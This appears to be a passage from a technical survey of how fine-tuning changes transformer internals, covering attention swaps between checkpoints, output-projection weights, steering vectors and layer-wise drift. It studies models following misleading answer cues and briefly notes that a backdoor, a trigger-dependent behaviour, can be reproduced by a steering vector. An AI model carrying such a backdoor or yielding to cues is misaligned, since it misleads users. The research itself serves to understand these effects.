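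Their main test rebuilt each fine-tuned model with its own singular vectors and the base model's singular values, scaled by one rounded factor per matrix type. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy went from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 65.5% to 61.7% on the harder MATH-500. The reasoning version's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 69.5% on GSM8K and from 32.7% to 41.5% on MATH-500. Its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the rebuilt model wrote shorter ones, which may explain the improvement.

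As a control, He and Cao used the singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model with the same architecture but different training data. Accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark. But those singular values were also roughly a third smaller, and the control applied the same factors as the main test, so the failure may come from the wrong overall scale rather than the wrong pattern of singular values.

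The singular vectors also rotated, and within each matrix the input and output directions did so in nearly the same way. He and Cao argue that this shared rotation carries the meaning the model learned in fine-tuning. When they undid the rotation on only one side, accuracy fell to zero.

The shared rotation may show only that the weights changed little. Suppose a 2×2 matrix has 1 and 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating its input and output directions together by 45 degrees changes each entry by just 0.005, but rotating only the output directions changes one entry by 0.71. A tiny weight change can also rotate singular vectors a long way if their singular values are close, and it rotates the input and output directions almost equally. Undoing the rotation on only one side would therefore break the model whatever the rotation meant.

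The replacement tests covered only instruction tuning and distillation. He and Cao found the same scaling and rotation in three models trained with reinforcement learning, but they did not rebuild those models to measure their accuracy.

### Swapping attention patterns between checkpoints

The effect of changed attention on behaviour needs a more direct test. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that included a cue, meaning a remark such as "I think the answer is B" that points to a wrong option without giving evidence. They measured susceptibility, their term for how much the cue raised the probability of that option.

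A few attention heads influenced how models responded to several kinds of cue. In cases where a cue had changed a correct answer to the suggested wrong one, Gupta and colleagues reset eight heads to their outputs without the cue. This restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers in three instruction-tuned models, while resetting eight random heads restored at most 8%. The tendency to follow cues was present before instruction tuning. On plain-text questions, the Llama-3.1-8B base model switched to the suggested wrong answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for its instruction-tuned version.

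Gupta and colleagues studied how later training changes this in two model families with public intermediate checkpoints, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, and finally RLVR. From the DPO checkpoint to the final one, susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons. On one set of cues, it rose by 0.075 in Tulu-3-8B and by 0.074 in OLMo-2-7B. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, whose RLVR update was 45 times smaller, relative to its weights, than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

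Gupta and colleagues then ran the same prompts through the DPO and final checkpoints and recorded the attention weights. In six middle layers, they replaced one checkpoint's attention weights with the other's for every head and token, changing nothing else. On held-out questions with suggested-answer cues, the swap moved each checkpoint's susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. The original difference was small, so the swap changed the probability of the wrong answer by only a few percentage points. The models still answered correctly without the cue. The result is based on 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo.

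They also swapped the components of attention one at a time. Each cell gives two figures, one for each direction of the swap.

| Taken from the other checkpoint, in the six middle layers | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 72%, 73% | 61%, 62% |
| Queries only | 50%, 46% | 57%, 54% |
| Keys only | 45%, 35% | 22%, 24% |
| Values only | 38%, 33% | 21%, 28% |
| One fixed query shift per layer | 51%, 50% | 23%, 24% |

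These shares don't have to add up to 100%, because each swap tests only whether one ingredient is enough to change behaviour. Queries had the largest effect in both models. The fixed shift is the average difference between the two checkpoints' queries at the last token, which Gupta and colleagues computed on separate questions. In Tulu, adding this one vector per layer worked as well as swapping the full queries, so the part of the query change that matters is mostly the same for every prompt. In OLMo, it had less than half the effect of the full swap, so more of the effect depends on the prompt.

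Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that swapping the middle layers should move susceptibility more than twice as far as swapping the strongest control set, which excluded the middle layers and the layers with heads that attend to the suggested option. Tulu failed this test. Two random sets of layers moved susceptibility by 63% to 74%, and both included layer 17, which contains an important head for passing on the cue's effect. Swapping layer 17 alone moved susceptibility by 64% to 68%.

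The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, leaving out all the layers they had linked to cue-following. Every set moved susceptibility by less than 30% in both directions. This supports the view that the effect comes from a particular group of layers, but in Tulu that group is larger than the six middle layers. The second round is not fully independent, because the researchers identified the role of layer 17 on the same questions they used for the new controls.

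The swap also worked for two new kinds of cue, moving susceptibility by 48% to 78% in the three cases where the checkpoints differed measurably. In these tests too, one random control in Tulu reached 47%, above the preset limit of 30%. In the single-ingredient swaps, values had more effect in Tulu than the researchers had predicted, and the fixed query shift had less effect in OLMo than they had predicted.

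### Changed attention can come from changed inputs

Attention can change even if the query and key weights don't, because drift from earlier layers changes their inputs. With the gain unchanged, the earlier split between new weights and changed inputs gives the change in a query as

ΔW_Q G x̂′_i + W_Q G (x̂′_i − x̂_i)

where x̂′_i is the normalized input in the fine-tuned model. Swapping attention weights or queries carries both effects over together. It shows that changed attention in those layers can change behaviour, but not that changes to their own query and key weights caused it.

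Gupta and colleagues also copied weights, but between a base model and an aligned one rather than between the DPO and final checkpoints. They replaced the query and output weights of six heads involved in cue-following in the Tulu SFT checkpoint with those from the Llama base model. On prompts chosen because another aligned model had followed the cue, the SFT checkpoint gave the suggested wrong answer 80% of the time before the copy and 81% to 82% afterwards. Copying the key and value weights, or a whole attention layer, also made little difference.

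A copied head still reads the receiving model's residual stream, so this result suggests that much of the difference lies in the head's inputs. Results from copying early layers support this. When Gupta and colleagues copied only the MLP weights of the first two layers from the SFT checkpoint into the base model, its rate of cue-following in chat format rose from 21% to 57%. Copying all the weights of the first 12 layers raised the rate to 90%.

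Adding a steering vector can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The researchers averaged the difference between the SFT and base models' layer 12 activations at the last token, on prompts without cues, and added it to the base model at that layer. Cue-following rose from 18% to 87%, compared with 78% for the SFT model on the same items. A random vector of similar size had no effect. However, the steered model was much less accurate without cues, so this vector does not reproduce the SFT model's behaviour in general.

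Very little training can produce a similar change. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. Its cue-following rate in chat format rose to between 86% and 94%, matching or exceeding that of the SFT checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples. The heads that attend to the suggested option also attended to it more often. But the training updated every attention and MLP matrix, so the result doesn't show which weights caused the change.

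Direct evidence about query and key weights would require copying only those weights between the DPO and final checkpoints, which Gupta and colleagues did not do.

### How far attention moves, and whether it matters

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They compared each head's attention before and after using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as the new distribution puts less weight where the old one put more. In the 1,000-token example, the change from 75% to 87% gives a divergence of only about 0.05.

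The averages for Llama-3.2-1B were very large, about 7 to 10. A divergence of 7 would result if the tokens that had received all the attention now received about 0.1% of it. For Llama-2-7B, the averages were between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models need less internal change because they already have more reusable features. But these two models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The measure also combines the effects of changed weights and changed inputs.

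Li and colleagues then estimated which connections in the fine-tuned models mattered most for each task. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones that mattered most. A large attention change may have little effect on the model's output if attention moves between tokens with similar value vectors or if later layers don't use the head's output.

In Tulu, Gupta and colleagues found that changing attention to the cue affected susceptibility more in the six middle layers than in the three heads most visibly connected to the cue. They adjusted those three heads, which attend to the suggested option, so that the heads attended to it as much as in the other checkpoint. Susceptibility didn't move towards the other checkpoint's level. When they instead scaled attention to the cue in the six middle layers to reach the same target, susceptibility moved almost all the way to that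 level.

A model's behaviour can also change a great deal when its query and key weights barely change. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) repaired a 1.1-billion-parameter Spanish-language security model that almost never produced correctly formatted tool calls, the structured commands that let other software act on a request. After 2,202 training steps, its rate of well-formed calls on 269 examples from the training corpus rose from 10% to 96%. In the last two of its 22 layers, the query and key matrices before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99988 to 0.99992, and about 94% of their entries were unchanged.

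These similarities correspond to a change of about 1.3% to 1.5% of each matrix's size, if that size stays the same. A 1.5% change to W_Q would alter a typical query by about 1.5% of its length if it were spread evenly over the 2,048 input directions. If the change were concentrated on a single direction, its effect there would be √2,048, or about 45, times stronger, and it could alter the query for an input along that direction by up to 70% of a typical query's length. As with the gains, a cosine similarity can't distinguish these cases.

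Santillana concludes that the repair taught the network when to produce the token that opens a tool call, because the token's embedding hardly changed. He calls this "routing", which is a broader claim than a change in attention. The value and output matrices in the first layer changed more than the late query and key matrices, and he did not restore or swap any weights to test which changes were necessary for the repair.

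## Changing value and output weights alters what attention writes

Changing the query or key weights can only change how a head weights the value vectors it already computes. Changing the value weights alters those vectors, and changing the output weights alters the directions in which the head writes them. Either change can therefore make a head write something new to the residual stream while it attends to the same tokens as before.

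### The change in a head's write

Suppose a head's attention weights A_ij and its normalized inputs x̂_j, gain included, stay the same. Let m_i = Σ_j A_ij x̂_j be the average input that token i attends to. The head writes W_O W_V m_i. If fine-tuning changes the matrices by ΔW_O and ΔW_V, the write changes by

ΔW_O W_V m_i + W_O ΔW_V m_i + ΔW_O ΔW_V m_i

This is exact, and the last term is tiny when both changes are small.

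A head of width k can write in at most k directions, which is 128 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing only W_V can make the head copy information it used to discard, but the head still writes it along the same 128 directions. Changing only W_O can open up new directions, but only for information that W_V already extracts. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* makes the related point that, to first order, changing an MLP's output matrix adds a term that has no counterpart when only the MLP's input shifts.

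The split between W_V and W_O is partly arbitrary, like the split between a gain and the matrix after it. Multiplying W_V by any invertible k × k matrix and W_O by its inverse doesn't change what the head writes. The size of ΔW_O alone therefore doesn't determine how much the write changes. For the same reason, a W_O copied into another model works properly only if that model's W_V arranges its k outputs in the same way.

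### When an update writes the same vector at every token

Let z_i = W_V m_i be the averaged value vector at token i, which W_O multiplies. The simplest possible change to W_O is a rank-one update, ΔW_O = uvᵀ, which changes the write by

(v · z_i) u

The added vector always lies along u, and v determines how much of it each token receives. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay et al., 2026) describes a rank-one LoRA update as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

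Suppose z is (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, 0) at three tokens. These vectors share a large first coordinate and differ only in the second.

| v | Amount of u added at the three tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | The same vector at every token |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.2, −0.2, 0 | A different amount at each token, averaging zero |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | Nearly the same vector at every token |

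The updates with v = (0.2, 0) and v = (0, 0.2) are equally large, but the one whose v aligns with what the tokens share has a much bigger effect. When v = (0.2, 0.2), which weights both coordinates equally, the common shift still accounts for 97% of the average squared length of what the update writes. Plain gradient descent also tends to produce common shifts, because it builds v from the vectors z_i.

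The same split works for an update of any rank. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) write it as ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ), where μ is the average input. ΔWμ is the same for every input, and ΔW(z − μ) averages to zero. They measured both terms in rank-8 LoRA updates to 18 language models on 17 tasks. For every type of matrix, ΔWμ typically accounted for 97% to 98% of the squared length of ΔWz. In the last tenth of the layers, this share fell to between 84% and 87% for W_O and the MLP matrices.

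Training explains only part of this common shift. Gröger and colleagues also tested LoRA updates with random weights. Across the 17 tasks, the drift on each input had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the mean drift, compared with 0.91 for trained updates. Activations share a large average, so almost any weight update produces a common shift, and training mainly determines its direction. The common shift from trained LoRA had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with vectors trained separately for the same task, compared with 0.06 for random LoRA.

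*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) bounds the error from replacing a weight update with a fixed vector. To first order, the mean squared error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the data and Q is an upper limit on how fast the update's effect changes with the input. For an update to W_O with fixed attention, the inputs are the vectors z_i and Q is the overall size of ΔW_O. With v = (0.2, 0.2) and u of length 1, the bound is 0.16 and the actual error is 0.027. A fixed vector is therefore a good substitute when the update is small or the inputs are similar.

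### Writing something new and re-mixing what is there

Changing the attention pattern only re-mixes the existing value vectors, so it can change what a head writes to the residual stream only as far as those vectors differ. A change to W_O can add a vector of any length in any direction.

Attention weights sum to one, so adding a vector δ to every value vector adds W_O δ to the head's output, however the head distributes its attention. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues found a steering vector that acted partly through a head's values. They had trained it after the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so only the last layer processed it. Adding the vector after that layer's attention, so that only the MLP and the final output received it, preserved over half of the accuracy gain. Also adding it to the input of a single head's value projection restored the rest, while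 adding it to the query or key input of any single head had little effect.

The researchers didn't find such a clear route in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where bypassing attention preserved about 70% of the gain and no single head supplied the rest.

### Why attention can't produce an exactly fixed shift

Some models, including Qwen2.5, have a bias that adds the same vector to every value. Changing this bias by δ shifts the stream by exactly W_O δ at every token. But the MLP in the same layer then receives the shifted stream, and the resulting change in its output depends on what else the stream contains at that token.

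Gröger and colleagues prove that no change to a single layer's attention parameters can shift the layer's final output by the same nonzero vector at every token of every input. The result covers changes to weights and biases, LoRA updates, and fixed offsets added to individual heads.

The proof has four conditions:

- The layer is pre-norm and uses RMSNorm, with the small constant ε set to zero so that scaling a vector doesn't change its normalized form.
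- The MLP is differentiable, and its output isn't the same for all inputs.
- The shift is the same for all nonzero input vectors, including ones that no real prompt would produce.
- The shift is measured after the MLP of the layer whose attention changed.

Sixteen of the 18 models in the study fit this description. The two exceptions are Gemma 2 models, which are peri-norm.

If every vector in the incoming stream is multiplied by a very large number, normalization removes the scaling, so attention writes the same vectors as before. These are now negligible next to the stream, so the MLP's response to them vanishes. If the layer's output still changes by b, attention itself must be adding b. At ordinary scale, the MLP would then have to give the same output with and without b. Its output would have to be constant along b and, since it doesn't depend on the length of its input, constant everywhere,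 which contradicts the condition on the MLP.

Without attention biases, a weight change cannot add exactly the same nonzero vector to the stream for every input, even before the MLP. Reversing the sign of every vector in the stream reverses all the queries and keys, which leaves their dot products unchanged, and reverses all the values. The head's output therefore changes sign, and so does any shift in that output caused by the weight change. A shift that is the same for both inputs must be zero.

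These results show that an attention change can't exactly match a fixed shift on every possible input. They don't limit how closely it can approximate one on real text, where activations share a large average.

### The claim that reasoning lies in the output projection

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, argue that W_O is the most important part of a model for reasoning, and perhaps the only one that matters. They first compared reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the models they were built from. W_O had changed more than any other type of matrix in the pairs with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and at least twice as much at 14 and 32 billion. In the 1.5 billion pair, it had changed the second most.

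They also divided each weight's change by its original value. These ratios formed two peaks for W_O and a single peak around zero for every other type of matrix. Shao and Wu take the two peaks as a sign that W_O has a special role, but they don't explain what produces them.

The distances are weaker evidence than they seem. He and Cao found that W_O is about 1.4 times as large in several of these reasoning models as in their base models, and scaling a matrix by 1.4 moves it by 40% of its original size without giving it any new directions to write in. But uniform scaling would produce a single peak near 0.4, so it doesn't explain the two peaks.

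In a more direct test, Shao and Wu copied one type of matrix at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model into its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with no further training. They then measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

| Copied from the reasoning model | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.067 | 2,421 |
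| W_O | 0.200 | 5,418 |
| W_Q, W_K and W_V | 0.000 | 2,058 |
| MLP weights | 0.000 | 15,532 |
| Everything (reasoning model) | 0.233 | 11,892 |

Copying W_O raised the score from two correct answers to six, one fewer than the reasoning model. That gain could be luck, since two models that both had a 13% chance of solving any given problem would differ by at least four answers nearly one time in five. The contrast with the MLP weights is harder to dismiss, because copying those turned the base model's output into repetitive nonsense.

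At 7 billion parameters, the copy again made answers longer but didn't notably improve performance on hard maths problems. Shao and Wu blame a mismatch between the two models' normalization parameters. When they copied those parameters along with W_O, the model still failed to reason well, which they attribute to a conflict between the new normalization and the remaining old weights. Failure would fit their explanation whether or not the normalization was copied, so these tests can't confirm it. Another possibility is that W_V had changed too much for the new W_O to process its outputs correctly.

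For larger models, Shao and Wu trained only some of the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions, and every run trained the normalization parameters. Each cell lists percent accuracy for the 32B model, then the 14B model.

| Also trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model, no training at all) | 16.7, 13.3 | 83.6, 81.0 | 48.5, 44.9 |
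| Embeddings and output matrix | 20.0, 13.3 | 75.6, 72.2 | 44.4, 41.4 |
| Embeddings, output matrix and W_O | 36.7, 26.6 | 89.0, 84.8 | 52.0, 48.5 |
| Embeddings, output matrix and all attention matrices | 30.0, 23.3 | 88.6, 85.4 | 52.5, 49.0 |
| All weights | 36.7, 26.6 | 90.6, 87.2 | 59.1, 53.0 |

Adding W_O to the trained weights matched full training on AIME at both sizes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it achieved only 33% of full training's improvement at 32 billion parameters and 44% at 14 billion. AIME has too few problems to separate the runs well. The 6.7-point drop from also training the other attention matrices is a difference of two problems.

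The runs with W_O also trained the token embeddings and the output matrix, because training didn't converge without them. Training those parts without W_O lowered the scores on MATH-500 and GPQA, so W_O contributed to the results. But no run trained a similar number of MLP weights, or the query, key and value weights alone, in place of W_O. The results therefore show that training W_O is enough for much of the gain in maths, but they don't show that W_O works better than other weights would.

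Shao and Wu set one type of matrix at a time to zero in layers 5 to 30 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B. The model still answered sensibly without W_O, but it produced nonsense without W_Q, W_K or any of the MLP matrices. Shao and Wu suggest that W_O therefore matters little for ordinary conversation. However, zeroing W_O also disconnects the query, key and value weights in the same layers, since their results reach the stream only through W_O. If the model can hold a conversation without W_O in those layers, it doesn't need those other weights for it either. The test suggests that attending to the wrong tokens does more harm than writing nothing, though the evidence is only the model's unscored replies in a few conversations.

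### Training a vector in place of the weights

A trained steering vector adds the same values at every token, so if it works as well as fine-tuning, the improvement doesn't require weights that write different values for different inputs.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the weights of four models and trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the vectors brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 87.2%, the same score as full fine-tuning. In the other three models, they scored 5 to 7 points below full fine-tuning, and a small LoRA update closed between half and five-sixths of that gap. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the required format, since the reward required the answer in a specified box and two of the models scored about 1% before training.

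*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also compares its single-layer vectors with full fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. All the trained models generated tokens by random sampling.

| Setup | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, always choosing the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
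| One vector at the best layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Compared with random sampling from the untrained model, the best single vector achieved 87% of full fine-tuning's gain in Qwen and 88% in Llama. But in Llama, the untrained model achieved two-thirds of that gain when it always chose the most likely token instead of sampling randomly. When every model chose tokens this way, the best vector achieved 90% of the gain in Qwen and 74% in Llama. These figures are slightly inflated because they use whichever layer scored best.

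The last-layer vector in Qwen mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

Fixed vectors can also reproduce the effects of fine-tuning outside maths. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that draw general conclusions from facts scattered through their fine-tuning data. In many cases, LoRA essentially added a constant steering vector, and steering vectors trained from scratch had the same effect. This was true even of a backdoor, where a model is supposed to behave differently only when a trigger appears.

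Gröger and colleagues tested how much trained LoRA updates rely on the part of their output that is common to all inputs. Replacing each update's output with its average preserved 85% of the accuracy gain on the 17 tasks, while removing the average preserved 61%. Either part alone can produce most of the improvement, so the success of a fixed vector doesn't mean the input-specific part does nothing. When the model had to memorize an arbitrary table of 26 words, the average preserved only 64% of the gain, and the rest of the update 19%.

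None of this supports a special role for W_O. A rank-one update to W_O could write nearly the same vector on real text, but so could an update to the MLP's output matrix.

### Fixed vectors in image and video models

Diffusion transformers generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. Their layers also add to a residual stream, but the tokens represent the image as well as the text of the prompt. Meral and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning could be reproduced in these models with fixed vectors. They froze each original model and trained the vectors so that its predictions matched those of the reinforcement-tuned model at each step, without using the reward.

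The vectors differed between layers, between image and text tokens, between early and late steps, and between the passes with and without the prompt, but were the same for every prompt and random starting point. They recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors had 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA update they replaced. When the researchers trained the vectors directly with reinforcement learning, the gains were slightly larger than those of the tuned models on both rewards they tried, legible text and human preference.

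A fixed vector can still have a different effect on each prompt. Consider an image token that gives a share m of its attention to the text, and suppose every text key shifts by δ_key and every text value by δ_val. If nothing else changes, Meral and colleagues show that the output of one attention head, before W_O, changes by

(m′ − m)(ō_text − ō_image) + m′ δ_val

Here m′ is the new share, and ō_text and ō_image are the attention-weighted averages of the old text and image values. The (m′ − m) term changes the mix of existing values, and the m′ δ_val term adds a new vector. Both terms depend on the image token, because its query determines m and how much δ_key changes m.

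The researchers then blocked this route in Stable Diffusion by making image tokens read the original model's text keys and values, leaving everything else unchanged. The vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain in legible text and 10.5% of their gain in human preference. The models tuned with reinforcement learning kept 26.4% and 24.5%. These results suggest that both methods work largely through what image tokens read from the text.

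The study's title goes further and claims that reinforcement learning in these models is activation steering, but the average shift that training produces differs from the vector that works best. Adding this average shift, the mean difference between the tuned and original activations, recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain in the image models. For legible text it recovered 21.5%, compared with 94.4% for the trained vectors, and the part of those vectors perpendicular to the average shift kept 96% of their gain.

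Fixed vectors also worked less well when supervised fine-tuning taught the model to draw something new. For six fictional people, they recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness, less than a LoRA update with the same number of parameters did.

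## How small changes add up, grow or fade across layers

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights of many sublayers at once, so each changed sublayer adds its own error to the drift from earlier sublayers. The drift after the last layer therefore depends on how large these errors are, how closely their directions align, and how later sublayers change the drift that reaches them.

### From one sublayer to the next

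Let δ_l be the drift in the stream entering sublayer l, and let F_l again include the sublayer's normalization. The earlier split between changed inputs and new weights then gives

δ_{l+1} = δ_l + [F_l(x′_l) − F_l(x_l)] + [F′_l(x′_l) − F_l(x′_l)]

The last bracket is the new error ε_l, the difference that the changed weights make on the same input. If the drift is small, the middle bracket is approximately J_l δ_l, where J_l is the sublayer's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives. This gives

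δ_{l+1} ≈ (I + J_l) δ_l + ε_l

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The formula becomes exact if J_l is the average Jacobian along the straight line from x_l to x′_l. Because attention moves information between tokens, δ_l has to include the drift at every token, and J_l includes the effect of one token's drift on another.

Unless fine-tuning changed the token embeddings, both models start from the same stream and δ_0 is zero. Applying the formula over n sublayers gives

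δ_n ≈ ε_{n−1} + (I + J_{n−1}) ε_{n−2} + (I + J_{n−1})(I + J_{n−2}) ε_{n−3} + …

Each error passes through the matrices of all the sublayers above it, so an error in the first layer passes through the whole network, while one in the last sublayer goes directly into the final stream.

### What happens to an error on its way up

The I in each factor comes from the skip connection, the path that carries the stream past a sublayer unchanged. If every J_l were zero, the final drift would be the sum of all the errors.

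Let c_l be everything that sublayer l adds to the drift, including both its response to the inherited drift and its own new error. Then

‖δ_{l+1}‖² = ‖δ_l‖² + ‖c_l‖² + 2 δ_l · c_l

Suppose the inherited drift has length 1 and c_l has length 0.5. The new drift has length 1.5 if the two point the same way, 1.12 if they are perpendicular and 0.5 if they are opposite. At an angle of 104 degrees, 14 degrees past perpendicular, the length stays at 1. The drift can therefore stop growing even if c_l opposes it fairly weakly.

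Normalization affects how strongly a sublayer responds. For RMSNorm, the Jacobian before the gain is

(1 / RMS(x)) (I − xxᵀ / ‖x‖²)

RMSNorm removes the part of the drift that lies along the stream and divides the rest by the stream's RMS. For example, the stream x = (3, 4, 0, 0) has an RMS of 2.5. A drift of (0.03, 0.04, 0, 0) only makes the stream longer, so the sublayer receives the same normalized vector as before. A drift of the same length at right angles to the stream, (−0.04, 0.03, 0, 0), changes the normalized vector by about (−0.016, 0.012, 0, 0).

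In a pre-norm model, normalization removes the lengthening only from the sublayer's input. The skip connection still carries the added component forward. Once later sublayers have added other vectors, that component no longer points exactly along the stream, so a change in length can become a small rotation. Post-norm models normalize the stream itself, which removes the lengthening immediately.

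Older errors also weaken as the stream grows. If the stream doubles in length and an error stays the same, the error's relative size halves, and so does its effect on the next sublayer's normalized input.

### A worked example

Suppose the changed weights in each of 32 layers add an error 0.5% as long as the residual stream at that point. If a layer's output is a tenth as long as the stream, the error is 5% of the output's length.

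Suppose also that each later layer multiplies the relative size of the inherited drift by a factor a. This factor combines the Jacobian's effect on the drift with the growth of the stream. A layer that lengthens both the drift and the stream by 5% has a = 1.

If all the errors point the same way, the total is 0.5% × (1 + a + a² + … + a³¹). Independent errors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squares of their lengths add, and the total is 0.5% × √(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a⁶²).

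| Errors in the 32 layers | Damped, a = 0.95 | Carried unchanged, a = 1 | Amplified, a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6% (0.9°) | 2.8% (1.6°) | 7.3% (4.2°) |
| Aligned | 8% (4.6°) | 16% (9.1°) | 38% (20.6°) |

Each angle is how far the stream rotates if the final drift is perpendicular to the original stream. The tangent of the angle then equals the relative drift. Drift parallel to the original stream would not rotate it.

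A factor of 1.05 per layer raises the first layer's error from 0.5% to 2.3% by the end, while a factor of 0.95 cuts it to 0.1%. The aligned total stays below 10% at any depth with a factor of 0.95, but with 1.05 it would reach 217% after 64 layers, far beyond the range where the approximation holds.

In the ordinary fine-tuning run by Peng and colleagues, drift was 6% after the first of 28 layers and 106% after the last. As a rough comparison, if every layer had added 6% with no amplification or damping, the total would have been 32% for independent errors and 168% for aligned ones. The measured 106% lies between these values and could come from either partly aligned errors or amplified independent ones.

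### Perturbing a single activation

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, kept the weights fixed, made small random changes to one token's starting vector in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and measured the resulting difference at each layer. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, behaved in qualitatively the same way.

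In the middle layers, the difference was proportional to the original perturbation, as a product of Jacobians predicts. The fitted exponent was 0.993 ± 0.007, where an exponent of 1 means that doubling the perturbation doubles its effect. The proportionality did not hold for very small perturbations, because 16-bit rounding alone created differences of about 0.0005.

Normalization may explain part of the early growth. The stream's norm is usually smallest in the first layers, so dividing by its RMS enlarges an error of a given size most there. The skip connection alone would have preserved the difference in the late layers, so the last layers' updates must have partly cancelled it. Jaca and colleagues suggest that this reflects the model settling on its next token, but they did not test the idea.

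They also computed the Jacobians of the attention and MLP blocks separately. In every layer, both blocks could lengthen a perturbation in at least one direction. A typical error may not grow, however, because they considered only the direction that each block stretches most and left out the division by the RMS before each block.

The experiment follows a single term of the unrolled sum, an error at the bottom of the network multiplied by the Jacobians above it. Fine-tuning adds a new error in every layer, so the resulting drift may rise and fall differently. For example, an error that starts in the last layer doesn't pass through the earlier layers that would have shrunk it. The proportionality still holds for small weight changes, because a Jacobian acts on an error the same way whatever caused it. The average growth may differ, since training can produce errors in directions that a random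 perturbation rarely has.

Khemais (2026) shows in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that changing an activation in one run can also have a different effect from editing the weights that produce it. Suppose a head writes 5 units of some direction on one text and 4 on another. Copying the head's activation from the first text into the second changes the amount written by 1 unit. Removing the direction from the head's weights changes it by 4 units, and also changes the amount written on every other text.

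Khemais also derives how such an edit spreads within a layer. If the edit changes the head's write by η, the output of the MLP in the same layer changes by approximately the MLP's Jacobian times η, even though the MLP's weights stay the same. The error in this estimate grows at most with the square of η's length, provided the MLP's response does not curve too sharply.

### Late layers write less relative to the stream

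Csordás and colleagues compared the length of each sublayer's output with that of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school maths problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

The stream grew quickly with depth, while the sublayers' outputs grew more slowly. Normalization gives every sublayer an input of similar size, so before training all their outputs have about the same expected length. Training could increase the weights in later layers so that their outputs grow as fast as the stream, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this.

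The same percentage error usually causes less relative drift in the second half of the network, because the outputs added there are shorter relative to the stream. A 5% error causes a drift of 1% if the output is 20% as long as the stream, and 0.2% if it is 4% as long.

Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, although it affected the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. This suggests that J_l is small in much of the second half, so errors that begin there reach the output mainly through the skip connection. Consistent with this, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) cites an earlier finding that I + J approaches the identity in the later layers of deep pre-norm models.

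### Small errors in every layer

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Rounding the weights introduces a small error in every layer, much as fine-tuning usually changes every layer slightly. Researchers can run the original and rounded models on the same text and measure the effect at each layer.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, did this for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, rounding the weights to 3 bits. They describe the squared relative drift R_l with

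R_{l+1} ≈ G_l R_l + Q_l

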